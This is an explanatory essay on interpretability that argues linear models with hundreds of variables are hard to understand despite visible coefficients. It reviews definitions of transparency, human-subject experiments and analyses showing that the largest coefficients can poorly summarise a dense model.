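# Why linear models with many variables are hard to understand

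## In what sense is a linear model transparent?

A linear model is a formula that predicts a quantity by multiplying each of several inputs by a fixed number and adding up the results. Gauss and Legendre used linear models at the beginning of the nineteenth century, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl recount in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), and lenders, doctors and physicists still use them or close variants. Part of their appeal is that anyone who has the formula can see every number in it and redo any prediction by hand. But people can read every number in a linear model with hundreds of inputs and still have little idea what the model does. Whether such a model counts as transparent depends on which of several meanings of the word is used.

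The general formula is

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are the variables (also called "features"), such as age or income. The b's are the coefficients (also called "weights"), and b₀, the intercept, is the prediction when every variable equals zero. A training procedure sets the coefficients, which then stay fixed. The usual procedure, least squares, uses examples with known answers to find the coefficients that minimize the average squared difference between prediction and answer.

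### A model with three variables

Take an invented model for the monthly rent of a flat, in euros:

rent = 300 + 12 × floor area − 80 × distance to the station − 2 × age of the building

Area is in square metres, distance in kilometres and age in years. For a flat of 50 square metres, 1.5 kilometres from the station, in a 40-year-old building, the formula gives 300 + 600 − 120 − 80 = 700 euros.

A coefficient's size depends on the units of its variable, so the largest coefficient need not belong to the variable that matters most. Distance has the largest coefficient here, but measuring it in metres instead of kilometres shrinks that coefficient from 80 to 0.08 without changing any prediction. To make coefficients comparable in size, analysts usually standardise the variables first, by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical value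 lies from the mean). Every variable then has mean zero and variance one. Suppose the flats in the data have an average size of 60 square metres, an average distance of 2 kilometres and an average age of 30 years, with standard deviations of 20, 0.5 and 25. Each new coefficient is the old one times the variable's standard deviation, and the new intercept is 800, the predicted rent of a flat that is average in all three respects.

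| Variable | Value | Coefficient | Term | Standardised value | Standardised coefficient | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 50 | 12 | 600 | −0.5 | 240 | −120 |
| Distance | 1.5 | −80 | −120 | −1 | −40 | 40 |
| Age | 40 | −2 | −80 | 0.4 | −50 | −20 |
| Intercept | | | 300 | | | 800 |
| Prediction | | | 700 | | | 700 |

It is the same model both times, but distance has gone from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

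The last column also shows why this flat's predicted price is 100 euros below the average. Its small size subtracts 120 euros, its nearness to the station adds 40, and the building's age subtracts 20. This is a local explanation, an account of one prediction. A global explanation covers the whole model, including which variables drive its predictions, how it treats different sorts of flat, and where it is likely to go wrong. Even a local explanation takes some work. Statistics courses give students the formula, but *Visualizing Linear Prediction* (2024) questions whether students can easily see from it which terms have the largest effect, or why the prediction for one case is unusually high or low, and proposes a diagram to help.

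A model with three variables normally uses all three, but in a model with 1,000 it matters a great deal how many coefficients differ from zero. Most or all of them do in a dense model, while in a sparse model all but a few are exactly zero, so a reader can ignore most of the variables. Least squares almost always produces a dense model. So does ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients and so shrinks them without setting them to zero. The lasso instead penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

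The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, publishes a table of algorithms, *Annexe 2*, for organisations that have to explain automated decisions. The ICO puts lasso and ridge in one row and rates both highly interpretable because they make models sparser, but ridge does not. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) reports that ridge models used to predict how particles move in a simulated glass were "not succinct enough to be interpretable".

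### Three senses of "transparent"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine-learning researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He separated three things a person might understand: the whole model, its parts, and the procedure that trained it.

He called the first simulatability, which a model has if a person can use the inputs and coefficients to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability is a weaker requirement, that each input, coefficient and calculation have a meaning of its own that a person can understand. Algorithmic transparency concerns only training, for instance whether one can prove that the procedure will settle on a single solution.

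Now try these on a dense linear model with 1,000 variables.

A linear model with this many variables is not simulatable. At ten seconds per multiplication, a single prediction takes nearly three hours before any adding up. Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition limit the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the limit at two variables for a person of normal cognition, which would rule out the rent formula. A dense linear model also offers no short cuts, because every prediction uses every coefficient. A decision tree, which predicts through a chain of yes-or-no questions, may have 1,000 nodes and still reach an answer in about ten questions, because each case follows only one path.

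Linear models with many variables are still largely algorithmically transparent. The average squared error, plotted against the coefficients, forms a bowl, and mathematicians can prove that a sound fitting procedure will reach the bottom. If there are fewer examples than variables, or if one variable is an exact combination of others, the bottom is a flat valley rather than a single point, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Adding a ridge penalty curves the valley floor and restores a unique answer. These guarantees are useful to someone who has to retrain the model, but they don't help anyone understand what the 1,000 coefficients mean together.

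Decomposability depends on the inputs. If the variables are quantities such as age, income and the number of late payments, each coefficient can still be understood, however many there are. But a set of variables is often large because somebody constructed many of them. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset for predicting the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. It has 81 variables: eight properties of the chemical elements, each summarised in ten different ways, plus the number of elements in the compound. One of the 81 is the weighted entropy of the thermal conductivity. Its coefficient is as visible as any other, but it is much harder to picture what it would mean to raise that quantity by one standard deviation and leave the other 80 unchanged.

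*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, ranks Lipton's three senses of transparency so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. In this ranking, a linear model that gains variables and interactions stops being simulatable, then stops being decomposable, until it can be analysed only with mathematical tools. This is usually what happens, but a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. If we remove the variable names from the rent formula, leaving 300 + 12x₁ − 80x₂ − 2x₃, anyone can still compute it in a few seconds without knowing what any part of it means.

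### Why people call linear models interpretable by design

The same survey makes a distinction, common in the field, between models that are interpretable by design and models that need a separate technique to explain them afterwards. Linear models belong to the first group. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the additive form, which seems to pair each variable with one number that measures its importance. Lipton cites FICO, the American credit-scoring firm, which gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear model whose sum goes through a curve that turns it into a probability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark that uses Lipton's three senses, counts linear models as decomposable on the ground that the size and sign of a coefficient directly indicate a variable's contribution.

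In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Räz (2024) takes understanding a model to mean grasping the function that leads from its inputs to its outputs. He identifies four properties that make this easy when the function is linear. It has a simple geometry, a flat surface over the space of inputs. Its coefficients have an intuitive meaning. The variables contribute separately, and their contributions add up. Finally, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, which Räz says is true only of linear models. In the rent formula, an extra square metre adds 12 euros to the rent of either a studio or a penthouse, so someone who has seen how the model responds to a change in one flat knows how it responds to the same change in any other.

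Small decision trees are also easy to understand, but for different reasons. A tree divides the space of inputs into boxes and makes one prediction per box, and knowing its prediction in one box doesn't help people infer its prediction in the next. People understand a tree from the top down, by following the divisions, whereas they can build up an understanding of a linear model from its behaviour at a single point. Räz concludes that no single property makes both kinds of model interpretable.

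A linear model with 1,000 variables has all four of Räz's properties. Its surface is flat, its terms add up, and its response to each variable is the same everywhere. Räz recognizes this and treats interpretability as a matter of degree, with more inputs making a model less interpretable. He grants that someone may understand well how linear models work in general and still fail to understand what a particular large one does.

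### Doubts about the label

Lipton argued in 2016 that no linear model is interpretable just because it is linear, and that a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Molnar and colleagues do count linear models as inherently interpretable, but they think this no longer holds for models with hundreds of variables and complex interaction terms. The ICO rates linear regression highly but gives a similar warning. None of them says how many variables are too many.

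Lipton also objects to the coefficients themselves, because the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Räz answers that this is a problem with using the model to understand the world, and that one can still understand the model itself. The distinction is real, but it won't satisfy many users, since most people who read this model's coefficients want to learn about flu.

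Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, go further than any of these. They list eight difficulties and recommend treating linear models just like complex ones when explaining them. Some of their objections are stronger than others. They argue that linear models have no local explanations because a coefficient is an average over all the training examples, so a rejected mortgage applicant cannot find out what weakened the application. But multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own value for that variable, as in the rent table, gives terms that account for the prediction exactly. They also object that standardising a variable removes its units, but dividing the coefficient by the standard deviation restores them (240 / 20 = 12 euros per square metre). They also point out that a straight line misdescribes a U-shaped relationship, such as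 the one they suggest between temperature and hotel bookings, but this makes the model wrong rather than unreadable.

Their objection about correlated variables is much more serious, and standardising the variables doesn't remove it. Oddly, their list of eight difficulties doesn't include the number of variables itself.

### Seeing every number and understanding the model

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) come closest to describing what is lost in a large model. They require a complete explanation to cover every part and to describe how the parts combine, in terms that a given audience can understand and use. With five variables, both requirements are easy to meet by listing what each variable contributes and stating that the contributions are added. With 10,000 variables, the first requirement is no harder to meet, since each variable still contributes its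 coefficient per unit. But stating that the 10,000 contributions are added only repeats that the model is linear. It doesn't explain which variables matter or why one person's prediction is high.

So a person can see every number in a linear model and still not understand at all what the numbers do together. Merry and colleagues make an exception for models whose variables fall into meaningful groups, and they use such groups to explain PREDICT, a heart-risk model used in New Zealand with 12 variables and three interaction terms. Their conclusion about the 10,000-variable case rests on a persuasive argument, but they did not test it on people.

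At least four things can make a linear model hard to understand even when a reader has access to it. The first is the number of variables, which determines how much there is to read and keep in mind. The second is density, or how many of the available variables the model uses, which may be only five out of 1,000. The third is correlation. When variables move together, "one more square metre, all else equal" may describe a change that hardly ever occurs, which makes the coefficient difficult to interpret. The fourth is interactions, extra terms that make the effect of one variable depend on the value of another. If the rent formula includes a term for floor area times distance, an extra square metre no longer adds 12 euros everywhere.

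## Do people follow a linear model less well as variables are added?

Most researchers assume that people follow a linear model less well as variables are added. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes this as a general assumption in the field and uses the number of variables as a convenient measure of an explanation's complexity. Far fewer researchers have tested the assumption with people. The usual argument for it comes from the psychology of memory.

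### Working memory

In his 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", the psychologist George Miller observed that most adults can repeat a list of about seven digits or words after hearing it once. Later researchers lowered the figure. People can repeat longer lists by rehearsing them under their breath and grouping the items, and Nelson Cowan argued that people can hold fewer items without these strategies. His *The Magical Mystery Four* puts that limit at three to five meaningful items for young adults.

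What counts as one item, or chunk, depends on what a person already knows. Someone who recognises the years 1789 and 1945 can remember the digits 1 7 8 9 1 9 4 5 as two items, while a small child has to remember eight. Similarly, an estate agent may think of floor area, number of rooms and number of bathrooms as one item, the size of the flat. The groups that Merry and colleagues used to explain a heart-risk model with 12 variables are chunks of this kind.

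A memory span of four or seven items doesn't imply that people can't understand a linear model with more coefficients than that. Work on explaining models, including *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), still cites Miller's paper, but a memory span measures what people retain once the list is gone, and someone reading a linear model has it on paper. To work out a prediction, the reader needs to hold only the running total and the next term, and can write down even those. A sum with 1,000 variables takes more time than one with three and offers more chances to slip, but it demands no more memory at any moment.

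Memory matters more when the reader wants an overall picture or wants to compare terms far apart on the page. The psychologist Graeme Halford's experiments suggest that it matters even more when variables interact, because the reader then has to consider several values at once. So the psychology gives a reason to expect trouble with long models, but it doesn't establish the maximum number of coefficients people can follow. Finding that limit requires testing people on models of different lengths.

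### Two variables or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, among them its floor area, its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. For some participants the model used only two of these:

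price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × floor area − 260,000

Prices are in dollars and area is in square feet. Other participants had a model that used all eight variables. To keep the two models alike, the researchers kept the intercept and the first two coefficients and fitted only the other six. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the main test were identical when rounded to the nearest $100,000. About half the people with each model saw its coefficients. The rest knew how many variables their model used but not how it combined them. Because the predictions were the same, any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

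The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group who had no model at all. After practising on ten apartments, each person with a model looked at a new apartment and guessed what the model would predict. Then the prediction appeared, and the person gave an estimate of the real price. The gap between the guess and the model's prediction is the simulation error, a direct measure of simulatability. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and with prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused anyone. The version of the paper published in 2021 prints the average simulation errors:

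| Model | First experiment | Second experiment (prices cut to a tenth) |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Two variables, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Eight variables, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $26,000 |
| Eight variables, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $22,000 |

Seeing the coefficients cut people's error in predicting the model's output by more than a third when the model had two variables, but slightly increased it when the model had eight. The group that saw the eight-variable model's coefficients had the most information about its model, yet predicted it worst. The researchers had predicted that people would do best with the visible two-variable model, but they noticed how poorly people did with the visible eight-variable model only afterwards. That would normally be a reason for caution, though the same pattern appears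 in both experiments.

Arithmetic alone can't account for the larger errors. Anyone who did the sum correctly would have come within $50,000 of the model's answer, with the difference due to rounding. The people with eight variables didn't need the full sum. Because the two models agreed after rounding, bathrooms and floor area alone gave the right answer for all ten apartments, and those two coefficients were on the screen with the other six. The six extra terms added $129,000 to people's errors, although they changed the model's prediction by an average of only about $32,000, according to the tables in the paper's appendix.

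The experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so we can't tell from them what went wrong. Probably few people calculated at all, even with two variables, or the errors in that group would have been much smaller. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who worked with the visible two-variable model began to make first guesses close to its predictions before seeing them. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the prices it assigned to a bathroom and a square foot. Eight coefficients are harder to remember from one apartment to the next than two, so the limits of memory may matter here after all.

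Another possible explanation is that the eight-variable model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which compensated for the correlation between rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants may have found it odd that an extra room lowered the price. The experiments compare only models with two and eight variables, so they don't show whether understanding falls steadily as variables are added or drops sharply at some point in between.

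### Better predictions of the model, but no better use of it

In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people followed the visible two-variable model about as closely as the hidden eight-variable one. Their own estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 with the first model and $151,000 with the second. The researchers had expected people to stay closer to the visible two-variable model. Following either model closely would have been sensible, because both were more accurate than the participants. People with the simple, visible model said they trusted its predictions slightly more, but they didn't follow them more closely, and the second experiment didn't reproduce the difference in stated trust.

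The third experiment, with 1,000 people, tried another measure. Participants estimated each price unaided, then saw a model and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated

weight of advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

which is 0 for a person who ignores the model and 1 for a person who adopts its prediction. Here too they found no significant difference between the two models.

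Having a model did help people estimate prices. In the first experiment, people without one misjudged the real price of ordinary apartments by an average of $331,000, compared with $232,000 to $248,000 for the four groups that had one. Which model they had hardly mattered. The group with the visible eight-variable model again had the largest average error of the four, but by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

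The models badly mispriced some apartments. One of these, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the rest of the floor plan. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see that coefficient corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment.

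The researchers offered two reasons. The first is information overload, in which people looking at a screen full of coefficients may fail to notice that the apartment itself is strange. In the third experiment, participants had considered each apartment before any model appeared. The second reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. For those who had predicted the model well, that guess was much too high.

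The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guess so that participants couldn't anchor on it. Half of them saw a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients valued the apartment at an average of $1.43 million, and people who didn't see them valued it at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap shrank from $110,000 to about $50,000 and was no longer statistically significant.

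These results fit the overload explanation but test it only indirectly, because a message that draws attention to a strange apartment would help anyone who had overlooked it, whatever the reason. According to a footnote in the 2021 version, the overload is visual, meaning that it concerns what people notice on a display rather than the load on their working memory. The fourth experiment also used only the two-variable model, because the earlier experiments had shown no strong effect of the number of variables on people's ability to correct errors. The results are therefore evidence that showing even two coefficients can distract people from the case in front of them, but they provide little evidence about the effect of adding more variables.

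### Counting operations

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) used the operation count as a measure of difficulty for any kind of model. This is the number of elementary steps, such as additions and comparisons, that a computer carries out to make one prediction. At each branching point in a decision tree, the computer performs three operations: it fetches a value, checks whether the path has ended, and makes a comparison. In their example, a prediction takes 17 operations if the path ends at a depth of five and 32 if it ends at a depth of ten. A linear model takes the same number of operations for every input, and each added variable increases that number.

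The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. For logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for each product, one for the total and one for the final conversion to a probability. They then had to say what the model would predict if one input changed, this time with their earlier working visible but no blanks to fill in. The variables were meaningless and had names like a and b, so the tasks tested simulatability but not decomposability. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

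| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Prediction after a change | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that trees and logistic regression are interpretable in this limited sense and that neural networks are not, because people did no better than chance at predicting how a change would affect a neural network's output. But participants scored low with logistic regression, even though they had instructions for every step. If everyone who failed to work out the original prediction guessed, only about 27% of participants worked it out. Participants also did not do significantly better with logistic regression than with the neural network on this first task, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar.

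People took longer as the number of operations rose. According to the paper's summary, accuracy also fell, but the detailed results show a clear fall only for trees. Logistic regression showed no clear trend, which is not surprising because the models had only two, three or five variables. The researchers had planned to include models with ten variables, but pilot participants took too long to do ten multiplications in a paid survey that also covered two other kinds of model.

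Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations. A linear model with a few dozen variables would also take more than 100. But the study didn't show participants any linear models or trees that required so many operations, so the failures may be due to the length of the calculation or to something about neural networks.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) also found different effects on time and accuracy for decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The study varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each rule's conclusion, and the number of "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that a person has to treat as one idea. Defining a chunk makes the rules shorter but gives the reader one more idea to process. According to Slack and colleagues' summary of the results from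 900 participants, greater complexity made people slower but had no significant effect on accuracy. Given enough time, people can apparently follow a longer set of rules accurately, at least over the modest range tested.

### Up to 32 concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied longer formulas, which are used to explain image classifiers. These are programs that decide whether a photograph shows, say, a bedroom or a kitchen. Each formula is a linear model whose variables are concepts that may or may not be visible in the picture. A bed might add 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table might subtract 1.5. Existing methods of this type used from 112 to 1,197 concepts, and the paper tested whether people could cope with so many.

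They recruited 125 people, again through Mechanical Turk. Some saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and others saw only example images. For each of ten photographs, the people given concepts marked which ones were present while the computer added up the scores for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the classifier would predict.

| Concepts | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions from people's marks |
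|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

With longer lists, people missed more of what was in the picture. They also spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with eight concepts and 1.4 with 32. The last column shows how often the scene with the highest score, calculated from the concepts people had marked, was the one the classifier chose. That rate stayed about the same as the lists grew, so the extra mistakes did not make the final prediction noticeably worse. People who had seen only examples got 60% right and needed 11.6 seconds per image, so even the short lists don't seem worth the extra time.

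Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend keeping explanations below 32 concepts, and give 32 as an upper bound in their summary, but their experiment doesn't support so definite a limit. No participant worked through a list of more than 32 concepts, and the results show no abrupt decline at that length. The number comes partly from a separate question, in which participants saw how often explanations of different lengths agreed with the classifier and picked the length they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. These choices show how much people are willing to read for a gain in correctness. The researchers suggest that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list than a casual user.

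The experiment also doesn't quite test how well people follow a linear model, because the computer did all the adding. Participants only supplied the values of the variables, which in most uses of linear models come from a database. Adding variables made their task harder because they had to check a longer list of facts against a picture. That difficulty matters to a doctor who fills in a risk score by hand, but much less to someone trying to understand a credit model whose inputs are already known.

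### Recent studies and their limits

Studies from 2026 mostly did not vary the number of variables. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) comes closest, but all its human participants saw exactly five. It asked people to predict the decisions of complex models with the help of explanations that gave each variable a positive or negative contribution. These contributions add up, much like the terms of a linear model. In interviews with 20 students, those who had no explanation used only a few of the variables. Those who saw the contributions, shown as coloured bars, added them up roughly. They often looked only at the longest bars and turned to the shorter ones when the result was close, and one just judged which colour there was more of.

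The researchers then built a computer model of these habits, fitted it to the answers of 335 people recruited online, and ran it with between one and nine variables. As variables were added, the simulated participants got worse without explanations but better with positive and negative contributions. This improvement is partly a product of the simulation's assumptions. A simulated person who adds contributions handles nine of them as reliably as two, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results suggest that real people do not. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for later studies with people.

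In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants rate how easy they find a formula, a verbal rule, a points scorecard and a simple tally, all from the same classifier. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) focuses on whether people understand the variables themselves, and leaves the effect of the number of specialised terms to future interviews.

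These experiments used at most 32 terms, and those that asked people to work with visible numerical coefficients used at most eight variables. A comparison of dense and sparse layers in image classifiers involved much larger models, but participants saw only a few of the terms. There seems to be no direct evidence on how well people follow a linear model with hundreds of variables, all visible. People who did worse with eight coefficients than with two would probably not do better with 500, but the size of the effect is unknown.

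The participants were also mostly lay people who had not seen the model before and used it for less than an hour. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day will know it far better. Experience might help people manage more variables, especially if they learn to group them, but we can't tell from these experiments how many more.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats simulation, the ability to predict a model's output, as only one component of understanding. Slack and colleagues call their tasks a lower bound because, in their view, a model isn't interpretable if people can't perform them. That seems too strict. A loan applicant who knows that unpaid debts hurt the application most understands something important about the decision, even if the applicant could never reproduce the score. People can also calculate a model's output without understanding what it means,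 as with the rent formula stripped of its variable names.

With hundreds of variables, asking people to simulate the model would be pointless, because everybody would fail or use a calculator. A useful experiment would have to set tasks that people face with such models, such as finding the variables that drive a prediction or spotting a wrongly entered coefficient. Nobody doing these tasks would read every coefficient with equal care, and most people would start with the largest.

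## Why is it not enough to read the largest coefficients?

Starting with the largest coefficients makes sense for a sparse model, because it has few others. In a dense model, hundreds of small coefficients, each negligible on its own, can together affect the predictions far more than the few large ones, so a reader who stops after the ten largest may know almost nothing about what the model predicts.

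### How much the top ten account for

Suppose the variables are independent of each other and standardised to a variance of one. A variable with coefficient b then contributes b² to the variance of the predictions, and these contributions add up. The k largest coefficients therefore account for

share = sum of the k largest squared coefficients / sum of all squared coefficients

With coefficients of 3, 2 and 1, for instance, the largest accounts for 9 / (9 + 4 + 1), or 64%, of the variation. The square root of the k largest terms' share is the correlation between the full model's predictions and those of a shortened model that keeps only those k terms. Keeping only the largest term in this example gives a correlation of 0.80.

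The table applies this to models with 1,000 variables and k = 10. The last column shows how often the shortened model agrees with the full one on whether a case is above or below average, assuming the variables are normally distributed. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Sizes of the 1,000 coefficients | Share of the top 10 | Correlation with the full model | Agreement on above or below average |
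|---|---|---|---|
| Only ten differ from zero | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Inversely proportional to rank | 94% | 0.97 | 92% |
| Normally distributed around zero | 8% | 0.29 | 59% |
| All equal | 1% | 0.10 | 53% |

All four models have the same number of variables, and three of them are dense, meaning they use every one. The ten largest coefficients can still summarize a dense model well. When coefficients are inversely proportional to rank, for example, the largest is ten times the size of the tenth, and later terms soon become too small to matter much. The top ten are a poor summary when a dense model's coefficients are roughly similar in size.

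Normally distributed coefficients are the most likely to mislead a reader. The ten largest are on average more than four times the size of the median one, so they stand out in a sorted list, yet they account for only about 8% of the variation. The largest 124 or so account for half of it, and the largest 445 or so account for 90%. This is a familiar case, since statisticians often justify ridge regression by assuming that the true coefficients are normally distributed.

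Anyone who has the coefficients can quickly calculate the share, and it is worth doing before relying on the largest ones. The formula doesn't hold when variables are correlated, because the terms partly reinforce or cancel each other.

### What a dense layer loses without its small coefficients

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) measured the loss in the final layers of neural networks. The earlier layers turn a sentence or a photograph into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called deep features. The final layer is usually a dense linear model that calculates a score for each class, with these features as its variables. The experiments used BERT, a language model, and ResNet-50, an image classifier. Both networks are old, but their final layers are ordinary linear models.

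The researchers kept the earlier layers and fitted a sparse final layer with the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties. They chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. Then they tested each layer twice more, once with only its k largest coefficients for each class and once with all the other coefficients. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

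| Task | Layer | All coefficients | Only the top k | Without the top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (k = 5) | Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object (k = 10) | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Places-10, ten kinds of scene (k = 10) | Dense | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

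In the sentiment task, someone who read only the five largest coefficients of the dense layer would have studied its least necessary part. Those five coefficients were barely better than guessing at telling positive from negative, and the layer performed almost as well without them. In the sparse layer, the five largest coefficients accounted for all of the performance.

The sentiment result is more extreme than the others. Keeping only the dense layer's ten largest coefficients preserved much of its accuracy on ImageNet and all of it on Places-10. But the Places-10 layer did nearly as well without those ten, so they weren't the whole explanation. Sparse layers weren't always easy to summarise either. In three of twelve tests on abusive comments, keeping only the five largest coefficients reduced the sparse layer's accuracy to chance.

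Some of the drops may also exaggerate how much information the missing terms carried. On insulting comments, the dense layer scored 72.7% with all its terms, but exactly 50% with only its top five terms, and exactly 50% again with those five removed. Half of the test comments were insults, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Removing terms can push every total to the same side of the threshold, and adjusting the intercept might recover some of the lost accuracy.

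A reader who looks only at the largest coefficients can miss a real fault. Wong and colleagues examined a version of BERT that other researchers had trained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of a toxic comment. In the sparse layer, such words made up 43% of the words most strongly linked to the features for non-toxic comments, which suggested that the training had overcorrected. Wong and colleagues tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments. The sparse layer then classified 74.4% of these comments as non-toxic, and the original dense layer did so for 62.2%. The dense layer had much the same fault, but it was harder to notice among its most heavily weighted features.

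### Are five variables a fair sample of a dense layer?

The same researchers tested whether people could predict what a layer would do. They used an ImageNet classifier they had trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images, because the features of such networks are easier to picture. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw five features that a layer used to recognise an object, each represented by its coefficient and a computer-generated image that strongly activated it. Without being told what the object was, they picked the best match from three photographs. An answer was correct if the layer gave that photograph the highest probability of showing the object.

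People were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33%. When the correct photograph showed some other kind of object, people were right 57% of the time with the sparse layer and 31% with the dense one.

But five features represent a sparse layer much better than a dense one. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so participants saw roughly an eighth of them. The dense layer used 2,048. To make the comparison fairer, Wong and colleagues chose the five at random from features whose coefficients exceeded 5% of the largest. If the dense coefficients were roughly normally distributed, about 1,750 would exceed that threshold, and five chosen at random would account for about 0.3% of the variation. Participants could hardly have done better than chance with so little information.

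The two sets of features may also differ in how recognisable they are. For the class "quill", the sparse layer's features seemed to pick out feathery textures and a glass bottle in the background. If a sparse layer tends to keep features that look like parts of the object, people would do better with it even if both layers had the same number of coefficients.

The experiment is weak evidence about how well people understand a dense layer after studying it at length, but better evidence that they learn almost nothing from a few random terms. Showing them the five largest coefficients would have been closer to how people read models, but it probably wouldn't have helped them much with the dense layer. When a network of the same type kept only the ten largest coefficients per class in its dense layer, its accuracy fell from 61% to 29%.

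### Which variables settle a decision?

The list of largest coefficients is the same for every case, so it doesn't show which variables settled a particular decision. If a linear model decides yes or no by comparing the total with a threshold, a short explanation called a sufficient reason can show this. A sufficient reason is a set of variables whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other variables take.

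Take a rule with four variables, each of which is either 1 or 0. The decision is yes when

5a + 4b + 3c + 0.1d

reaches 7.5. An applicant with a, b and d equal to 1 and c equal to 0 has a total of 9.1. The values of a and b alone contribute 9, so they settle the matter, and c and d could be anything. Neither a nor b is enough without the other.

A smallest sufficient reason for one decision is easy to find, even with 1,000 variables. For a yes decision, we can give every variable its least favourable value, then restore the applicant's real values one at a time, beginning with the one that raises the total most, until the total reaches the threshold. Because the terms add up, no other set of the same number of variables could raise the total more.

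A smallest sufficient reason may still be too long to read. Suppose a model has 1,000 binary variables, each with a coefficient of 1, and a threshold of 500. For an applicant with 510 ones, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason immediately, but that reason contains 500 variables.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that each model has exactly one minimal set of variables that settles the decision for every possible applicant. This set contains every variable that can ever change a decision, so finding it means working out which variables a reader can safely ignore.

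Whether d can be ignored depends on the threshold, even though its coefficient is only 0.1. Without d, the total can only be 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 or 12. If the threshold is 7.5, adding 0.1 never turns a no into a yes, because 7.1 is still too low and 8 is already high enough. But if the threshold is 7.05, d decides the outcome for an applicant with b and c but not a, whose total is 7 without d and 7.1 with it.

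To know whether d can matter, we have to check whether any combination of the other variables falls short of the threshold by 0.1 or less. Three other variables have eight combinations, and 999 have more than 10³⁰⁰.

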